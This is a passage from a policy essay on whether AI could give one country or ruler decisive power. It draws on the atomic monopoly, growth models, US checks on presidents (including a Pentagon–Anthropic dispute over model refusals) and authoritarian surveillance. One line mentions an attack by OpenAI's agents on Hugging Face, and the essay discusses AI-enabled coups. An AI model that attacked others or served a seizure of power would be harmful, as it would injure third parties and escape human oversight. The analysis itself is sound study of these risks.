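A larger army would have been the obvious answer to that problem, but Americans wanted their soldiers home. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later. Truman also rejected preventive war on principle, and in 1950 publicly called it a weapon of dictators.

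But not everyone in Washington shared his principles. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that American officials and strategists took preventive war much more seriously than historians had assumed, and kept discussing it until 1954. The "wasting asset" was the American nuclear lead, which lost value as Soviet forces grew. He also found that American policy became bolder as the arsenal expanded in the early 1950s. By 1953 the United States officially had 1,169 nuclear weapons, but it had long since lost its monopoly. A large lead over a rival with a few bombs seems to have given Washington more confidence than sole possession of a small arsenal.

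Americans also expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1947 the military's joint intelligence committee suggested that a Soviet bomb was 10 to 15 years away, though the air force's representatives thought it might come as early as 1949. Officials who expect a monopoly to last a decade have less reason to risk a war to preserve it.

The Soviet army and American politics together explain most of the American restraint. The army made it dangerous to threaten the Soviet Union, and voters and the president were unwilling to build the forces that would have reduced that danger. A different president might have tried coercion, but he would have started with nine bombs and a Europe vulnerable to Soviet attack.

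### Could a country with AI outgrow everyone else?

Atomic bombs could destroy factories, but the American monopoly on them added nothing to the country's output and supplied none of the soldiers it would have needed to hold Europe. AGI could raise output and do the work of soldiers if it ran factories and robots as well as computers, and its owner could use the extra output to build more of all three.

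Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without attacking anyone. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Today's economies can't use their output to buy more people. With AGI and robots they effectively could, and the extra workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy grew. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

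The simplest version of the model makes the growth rate proportional to output. If Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant, its output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

Suppose that the leader starts with an output of 110 and the follower with 100, and that k is 0.001. The leader's economy is growing at 11 per cent a year and the follower's at 10 per cent. If those rates never changed, the leader would be about 20 per cent ahead after nine years. In the model, the rates rise with output:

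| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader as a multiple of follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 244 | 200 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 917 | 500 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 11 |

A lead of 10 per cent has become elevenfold, mostly in the last year. No real economy could follow this curve for long, because the formula gives infinite output a few weeks later. Shortages of energy, materials or time to build would slow growth before then. The model shows how a small lead can grow, but not when this would happen or whether those limits would take effect before the lead became decisive.

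It also leaves out trade. Followers that trade with one another grow as a single large economy, so a leader with less than half of world output would fall behind them. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought suggests that a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A share that starts at a quarter cannot rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the country's share would be about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a coalition could meet the threshold more easily than any single country.

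No country can yet make everything it needs. An American government that cut off trade would lose, among other things, the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips. It might accept the loss if growth were fast enough to make up for it within months, or it might reduce its dependence gradually. It could also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

Forethought takes copying much more seriously as an obstacle. The leader has to invent things, while followers can study, buy or steal them, as Japan and China did with many technologies in the twentieth century. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods from American companies. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. If German workers used instructions from American AI to build robots in German factories, the robots would be in Germany and could build more there.

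To prevent this, Washington would have to bar American companies from making some of their most profitable sales. The country would be poorer for a time, and many Americans would object to shutting out friendly democracies. Forethought thinks such an effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian states, or from a small group that had seized the American government and could order the economy to comply. An AI-enabled coup in the United States could therefore make it easier for the country to dominate others.

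The argument excludes military force by design, but the atomic case suggests that this is a large omission. Stalin could answer an American threat by endangering Western Europe. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, and either might threaten war before it became too weak for the threat to matter. If the leader had claimed most of the solar energy and raw materials in space by then, its advantage could also outlast the technology that produced it.

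### Adoption may be slow

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform economies so suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big improvements came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

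They expect AI to take a similar path, especially where mistakes can kill people or the law requires someone to be responsible. A hospital can't safely adopt a new system each time a laboratory releases one. On this view, a country could have the best models in the world and still grow at an ordinary pace, giving its rivals years to catch up. Forethought worries about how quickly technology spreads between countries, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor describe how slowly it spreads within one. Fast copying and slow adoption would both make it harder for the leader to pull away.

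The early atomic force fits their account. The bomb had one purpose and the military's full backing, yet three years after Hiroshima the Air Force still lacked the crews, aircraft and assembly teams to use it properly. Software can be scaled up faster, though. Each assembly team took six months to train, but once one copy of an AI system can do a job, its owner can run thousands more as soon as there are enough computers.

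In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to adopt AI. They can use it in their own research, where few outsiders need to approve it, and better AI could then overcome some of the obstacles to adoption elsewhere. Later that year, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their critics published a joint article. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a strong form of AGI existed, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how close it was.

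Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that one country's economy will soon outgrow the rest. It is a weaker reason to doubt that one country will gain a military lead, because a government can order its cyber command to use a new system without waiting for the rest of the economy. The government would still have to test the system, connect it to weapons and train people to rely on it.

### Signs that a lead is becoming decisive

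Being the only holder of a technology is weak evidence of dominance, since the United States was the only holder in 1948 and could not open a road to Berlin. Other observations would be more informative:

- The leader's growth rate rises year after year and its rivals' rates do not. This would show up earlier than its share of world output. In the worked example, the leader is less than twice the follower's size a year before it is eleven times as large.
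- Rivals take longer to match each new system. If China's usual lag of a year or less grew to two years and then three, something would be blocking the copying.
- A country or bloc approaches half of world output while refusing to sell its best AI and machines to everyone else. A large share means less if it is still selling them.
- The leader no longer needs foreign chips, tools or factories, and its robots are building more robots mainly on its own territory.
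- Rivals can no longer be confident of retaliating. The leader might be able to track their missile submarines, shoot down most of their warheads or disable their command systems.

A government could gain a decisive advantage if its rivals lost the ability to retaliate, even if the economic signs never appeared. Outsiders would also have the most trouble detecting this loss, because a government that had found every enemy submarine would have good reason to keep that secret.

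## What restrains an elected government that holds the technology?

Aschenbrenner relies on courts, the constitution and military officers to restrain an American government that holds superintelligence. Four cases test how well such checks work: the custody of atomic bombs, secret surveillance of Americans, a failed declaration of martial law in South Korea, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

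### The bomb: from a civilian commission to one man's order

In July 1945 the Army's bomber force had standing permission to drop atomic bombs on Japan as soon as they were ready. Truman ended that permission on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. He told his cabinet that he hated the idea of killing another 100,000 people. The Army's chief of staff noted that nobody was to use another bomb without the president's express authority.

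Congress then took the bomb away from the Army through the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. At the start of 1947, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the factories, the nuclear material and the finished weapons. But the act also let the president direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces, so any president could end civilian custody.

The military asked for custody of the atomic bombs in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, and Truman refused. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Truman said the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. In the summer of 1950, after the Korean War began, he sent bombs without their nuclear cores to bases abroad. In April 1951 he gave the Air Force the cores for nine bombs.

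Eisenhower went much further. Bombers on alert at dozens of bases could not wait for a civilian to arrive with the core, and newer weapons had the nuclear material sealed inside. For several years the commission kept custody of the largest bombs only on paper, by appointing military officers at the bases as its custodians. The armed forces held most of the stockpile by the end of the 1950s, and President Johnson gave them the last finished weapons in 1967. Civilian custody disappeared over about twenty years without Congress repealing the principle behind it. A law that put military AI in civilian hands would come under the same pressure once commanders needed the systems to respond in seconds.

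The president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack has even less basis in law. It grew out of Truman's decision in August 1945 and a National Security Council paper of September 1948, which left the choice to the president. Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. From 1962, coded locks made it harder for an officer to fire a weapon without permission. The locks do not restrain a president, who can order an attack without the agreement of Congress, a court or the defence secretary.

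The remaining restraint is that subordinates may question or refuse an order. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House, though he had no clear legal power to do this. Senior officers have since said that they would refuse an illegal order, but they might have only minutes to decide whether an order was legal.

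No president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, which supports Aschenbrenner's confidence in American government. But fear of Soviet retaliation explains much of that restraint after 1949, and the rest came mainly from the presidents themselves.

### Surveillance: decades between abuse and reform

Secret surveillance is a harder test, because the people whose rights a government violates may never find out. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the American intelligence agencies. It found that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained from three telegraph companies, without warrants, copies of most telegrams leaving the country. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters. The FBI had tried to break up political groups and had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. Every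 administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's had accepted political intelligence from the agencies.

| Programme | Began | Public learned of it | Ended | Years in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of international telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | 1975 | 30 |
| CIA mail opening in New York | 1953 | 1974 | 1973 | 20 |
| FBI campaign against political groups | 1956 | 1971 | 1971 | 15 |
| Bulk collection of telephone records | 2001 | 2006 in the press, 2013 with proof | 2015 | 14 |

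Courts and Congress did little until outsiders had exposed the programmes. Burglars broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and sent its files to newspapers, and the journalist Seymour Hersh revealed the CIA's domestic spying in December 1974. One official, the chief postal inspector William Cotter, helped to stop an abuse from inside. He told the CIA that he would no longer let it open letters unless someone more senior approved, and the agency gave up the programme in 1973.

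Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, 33 years after the telegram programme started. The act required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Church had warned in 1975 that "there would be no place to hide" if a dictator ever turned the NSA's technology on Americans.

The new court didn't prevent the next large programme. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect records of Americans' telephone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. The programme ran for more than four years without a court's approval. In 2006 the government asked the surveillance court to approve it under the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The judges, who heard only the government's side,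 accepted that nearly everyone's call records were relevant. They approved the collection and renewed their approval about every 90 days.

Members of Congress who knew about the programme could not discuss it in public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Three months later the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the Patriot Act had never authorised bulk collection, Congress banned it in June, and the NSA stopped in November.

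The NSA's bulk collection of phone records lasted 14 years, but it ended about two and a half years after Snowden's leak. American institutions can correct an abuse fairly quickly once the public has proof. But the correction was narrow. Telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA could still obtain those of people linked to a suspect. In 2017 it collected more than 500 million call records this way, starting from 40 targets.

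A company could refuse to cooperate. In 2001, Qwest, a telephone company in Denver, reportedly refused the NSA's request for records because its lawyers doubted that the request was legal. The NSA kept collecting records from the other companies.

### South Korea: six hours in December

South Korea's checks worked much faster. At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition of sympathy with North Korea. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it, so its members hurried to the building.

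Police closed the Assembly's gates, and some members climbed the fence. Crowds gathered outside and argued with soldiers. Helicopters carrying special forces landed shortly before midnight, after air controllers had delayed their clearance to fly over central Seoul. When the soldiers broke in through windows, the Assembly's staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m. the members voted 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law, and Yoon lifted it at about 4.30.

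The soldiers were armed and could have forced their way into the chamber. Kwak Jong-geun, the special forces commander, testified that he did not carry out a telephone order from Yoon to break down the doors and drag the members out. Yoon denied giving the order. A colonel in another unit testified that he had told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their duty only passively.

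Machines that obeyed the president would probably have changed the result. The vote needed 151 members, so keeping out 40 of the 190 who attended would have prevented it. Armed robots could have surrounded the building without stopping to argue with the crowd, and a colonel could not have kept them waiting at a bridge. Yoon would also have needed to tell fewer people about his plan.

Yoon failed partly for other reasons, though. The operation was hurried, the troops arrived late and many did not know why they were there. Machines built to refuse any order to stop the Assembly from meeting could also have protected it better than the soldiers did. In July 2025 the Assembly barred soldiers and police from entering its premises without the speaker's permission. A robot could follow that rule more reliably than a frightened conscript, but only if nobody in the defence ministry could change its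 instructions. That condition matters because Yoon's own defence minister had recommended martial law.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American forces have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

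The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency that promised to use Claude only lawfully could still buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and use AI to combine many such purchases into a detailed file on almost everyone.

The Pentagon argued that a company should not decide how the armed forces fight. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the military call them in real time if it needed an exception. If so, a commander in the middle of an operation would have needed a supplier's permission. This is the strongest form of the argument from legitimacy, and it doesn't depend on the Pentagon wanting to spy on Americans.

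Instead of just finding another supplier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, starting on 24 February 2026, to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, even though the second implied that the military could not do without it. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

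### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth then designated Anthropic under two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges to the two designations go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both.

| | Defence supply-chain law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal supply-chain law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
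| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The Pentagon had written in a memorandum that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without first giving the company a chance to answer.

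Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary that might sabotage its own product. The company could not see, alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it. When this became clear, the government dropped its argument that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle and argued instead that it might tamper with a later version. Michael also undermined the claim that Anthropic was an adversary when he emailed Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat.

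The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted only part of what Anthropic asked for. Judge Lin rejected the company's claim that Trump's order had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not supported the claim well enough. She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington applied the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas added that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

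The majority also found no retaliation, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The majority held that a chance to object afterwards was enough for due process, because the government had reason to act quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes its view that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

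Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law against hostile and deceptive acts, not against an American company that openly restricts its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. National Law Review adds that the government might now designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

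The courts reached different conclusions partly because they viewed the technology differently. In Lin's account, the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and the refusals that had troubled the government occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. That weakens the majority's fear about the military's version. But Anthropic could train a future model to refuse, so the fear isn't baseless. The majority's reading is also a problem for anyone who hopes military AI will refuse to take part in a coup. A supplier that trained its models to reject unlawful orders might be "manipulating" them, which would let the secretary exclude it.

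Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, just 27 days after Trump's order. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. The court compared "financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's ruling therefore protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and Pentagon contractors' unrelated work, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

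Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

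Even a complete victory for Anthropic in court would not stop the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The courts considered how the government may treat a supplier that refuses to allow those uses, not whether the uses should be legal. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater", though he was judging a competitor. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is its own directive, which it can change.

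The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court, says Congress has failed to write privacy protections into law and has left Americans dependent on what private companies will agree to (*Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Homeland Security News Wire). A supplier's refusal can draw attention to a danger, as Anthropic's did, but it restrains the government only if every other capable supplier refuses too.

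### The export-control order of June 2026

In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, using export controls that normally keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers. Courts played no visible part. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

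The administration gave national security as its reason, and speed is an advantage if a model really is dangerous. But Congress has never passed a law specifying when the government may withdraw an AI model or what evidence it needs. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call such measures "presidential regulation", which they consider less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary agency rule-making.

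Export-control law also makes it hard to challenge the government in court. Congress exempted most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets companies ask a judge whether an agency acted reasonably. Anthropic had used that act successfully against Hegseth. A company without that option has a strong reason to negotiate in private. If it does, the public doesn't learn what it promised the government.

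### What the new Congress could change

A Congress willing to confront the president could write the missing laws. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026. The new members take office in January. If all the Democrats voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and 11 to reach the 67 that override a veto. An override would also take 290 votes in the House, about 40 more than the Democrats have.

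Wiblin mainly wants to slow the race between AI companies, but his ways around a veto could also help restrain the government. Congress could add limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons to the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to reject. The same bill could require proof of hostile intent before the Pentagon calls a supplier a risk, which would settle the argument over the word "manipulate". Senators could hold up nominees until the nominees explained how they would use AI.

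Congress's most useful power may be investigation. The majority party controls the committees, which can make officials and company staff testify under oath. Hearings could establish which AI systems the Pentagon uses, on whom, and what it has asked suppliers to remove. The surveillance reforms of 1978 and 2015 both came after the public learned what the intelligence agencies were doing.

But the presidents at the time accepted those two reforms and signed them. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and Wiblin expects that only another shock, at least as great as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, would win enough Republican votes to override a veto. In 1973 Congress overrode Nixon's veto to pass the War Powers Resolution, which was meant to stop presidents from keeping troops in a war for more than 60 days without congressional approval. But when the American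 air campaign in Libya reached that limit in 2011, Barack Obama's administration continued it, arguing that the bombing did not amount to "hostilities".

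## What authoritarian governments do with technologies they control

Congress, the courts and the press have restrained American governments, though often slowly. Authoritarian governments weaken or abolish such checks. Researchers can partly measure whether these governments last longer and repress more when they control a technology, and the best evidence comes from radio in Germany and facial recognition in China.

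### German radio under two governments

Until 1929 German radio carried concerts, lectures and weather reports but almost no politics. The elected governments of the Weimar Republic then began to broadcast political news that favoured them and kept the Nazis off the air. Nazi politicians spoke on the radio four times between 1923 and 29 January 1933. Hitler became chancellor the next day. In the five-week campaign for the March election, Nazi politicians appeared on the radio 28 times, and no other party except Hitler's coalition partner appeared at all.

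In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues used this reversal to measure how control of the radio affected the Nazi vote. They calculated signal strength in each of 958 districts from the terrain and the transmitters' position, frequency and power, and they had the number of radio subscriptions per district for 1931 to 1933. Districts with good reception tended to be richer and more densely populated, so simply comparing them with other districts could mislead. The researchers therefore also tracked the Nazi vote within the same district as radio coverage grew, and checked that radio had no apparent effect on votes cast before it carried politics.

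Radio hurt the Nazis while the Weimar governments controlled it. The party won about 18 per cent of the vote in September 1930, and Adena and colleagues estimate that it would have won 22.3 per cent without radio. After the Nazis took control of broadcasting in January 1933, radio helped them. They won 43.9 per cent of the vote that March, compared with an estimated 41 per cent if radio had been switched off in January. The difference of 2.9 points is about a quarter of their gain since November 1932. They also benefited from violence, arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings.

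Propaganda also made repression worse once the dictatorship was secure. Where people could hear Nazi radio, more of them wrote antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and the regime deported more Jews, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. The effect was strongest in towns with a long history of antisemitism. In places with historically little antisemitism, the broadcasts reduced both the letters and the deportations.

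People who accept government control of a technology because the present leaders seem decent are also accepting it for those leaders' successors. In the second half of 1932, the last German governments before Hitler put the regional radio broadcasters under the interior ministry and ordered every station to give ministers a daily programme. When Hitler took power in 1933, he inherited the same transmitters and a system that was already centralised.

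### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether AI helps an established dictatorship keep order. It matches news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts and with records of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software.

Local police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a large city or region) rose by one standard deviation, facial recognition purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

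It is harder to tell whether the software worked, because the police bought it in places where people were already likely to protest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and poor visibility helped to predict where else protests would occur. If facial recognition suppresses protest, weather that usually favours unrest should lead to less unrest in places that already have the software than in places that don't.

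The effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller in prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI, and at least half smaller where the police had also bought many cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because well-run or richer places were calmer. The main estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but becomes significant once the calculation allows for differences in population.

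The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many were for shops and other commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. One reason may be access to police data. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people. In this industry, spending on repression supported innovation, which gave the police better tools. Economists have often expected the opposite, that dictatorships would fall behind because rulers fear change and may seize what inventors earn.

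Beraja and colleagues measured protest, not regime survival, and they don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright studied survival directly. Between 2000 and 2017, 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed. On average, the survivors used much more digital repression than those that collapsed. But a rich and well-organised dictatorship can carry out more surveillance and would probably last longer even without it, so the comparison can't show how much the technology helped.

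### Language models join the police and the censors

Chinese police have recently added language models to these systems. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the "City Brain" of Pudong, a district of Shanghai. It tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish disposal, and by 2021 it reportedly had at least 290,000 cameras. One town in the district ordered software to spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. Residents cannot get cleaner streets from this network without also accepting that it warns the police about protests.

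Hangzhou, another large city, added the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to its own City Brain in February 2025. Ryan and colleagues think such models are most useful for sorting large amounts of data so that officials can act quickly. They warn that officials and suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate what the systems can do. The older technology is good enough to frighten people. During the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police traced demonstrators who had covered their faces and warned them at home. The government still abandoned most of its Covid restrictions within weeks, which gave the protesters much of what they wanted.

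AI now does much of the censorship too, and can delete banned posts within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship software to smaller companies, which makes obeying the law cheaper for everyone. But Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements and found that companies still need people to judge cultural and political meaning.

Chinese chatbots also censor. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese ones refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of the questions, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for Western models. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that poorer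 technology was not the main cause.

A government can also influence foreign models, because they learn from text its media have published. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this effect. Commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of places with less press freedom, although that comparison is only a correlation.

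Repression does not require exclusive control of the technology either. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts, since banned by OpenAI, whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. According to their promotional material, the tool's findings could go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. Governments can also buy complete systems. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria. Democracies are buyers too, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that several American police departments have used software to predict crime. Dictators denied the most advanced AI would therefore still have plenty of tools for watching their citizens, though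 they might not have machines that could replace their soldiers.

### Why the files did not save East Germany

East Germany had perhaps the most thorough surveillance of any state before computers. The Stasi's files filled more than 100 kilometres of shelves. In June 1989 it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, but the government still lost control of the country within months.

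On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where around 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting. Some militiamen had refused to turn out. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The city's acting party chief telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer and let the march go ahead, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

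The Stasi could watch 2,500 activists, but it would have needed a great deal of help to arrest 70,000 people. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Large nonviolent movements drew in people from every part of society, including the relatives and neighbours of soldiers, and they had a much better chance when members of the security forces changed sides or refused orders. Such defections occurred in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns. The rest succeeded for other reasons, for example because strikes or the loss of business and foreign support hurt the government too much for it to continue.

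A few refusals are not enough to stop a government from using force against its own people. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the demonstrators in Beijing. His superiors replaced him and later imprisoned him. Other units obeyed, and on the night of 3 June they killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

Nonviolent movements have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 per cent had won since 2010, down from about 65 per cent in the 1990s. Surveillance may be part of the reason, but Chenoweth gives more weight to changes in the movements, which have become smaller and rely too much on street demonstrations.

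Some of the limits on these regimes depended on human enforcers. Armed machines controlled by the East German government would not have hesitated in Leipzig as its human forces did. China has already begun, on a small scale, to replace police officers with technology. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces there hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

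Other limits had little to do with enforcers. East Germany was deep in debt to the West, Hungary had opened its border to fleeing East Germans, and Mikhail Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in their barracks. Robot soldiers would not have paid the debts or brought back the doctors and engineers who had left. Nazi radio propaganda failed wherever listeners were unwilling to believe it, however loyal the broadcasters were. AI would weaken these limits only if it also made the state rich without relying on its people and made its propaganda much more persuasive. The theory of permanent dictatorship assumes technology far beyond facial recognition, so the record in China neither confirms nor refutes the theory.

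### What the people gained

Authoritarian governments have also used technology to save lives. Soviet life expectancy rose from about 44 years in the mid-1920s to nearly 69 by the late 1950s, helped by vaccines, antibiotics and cleaner water. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox worldwide, and the Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The last natural case was in 1977, when the same government was also running a secret biological weapons programme.

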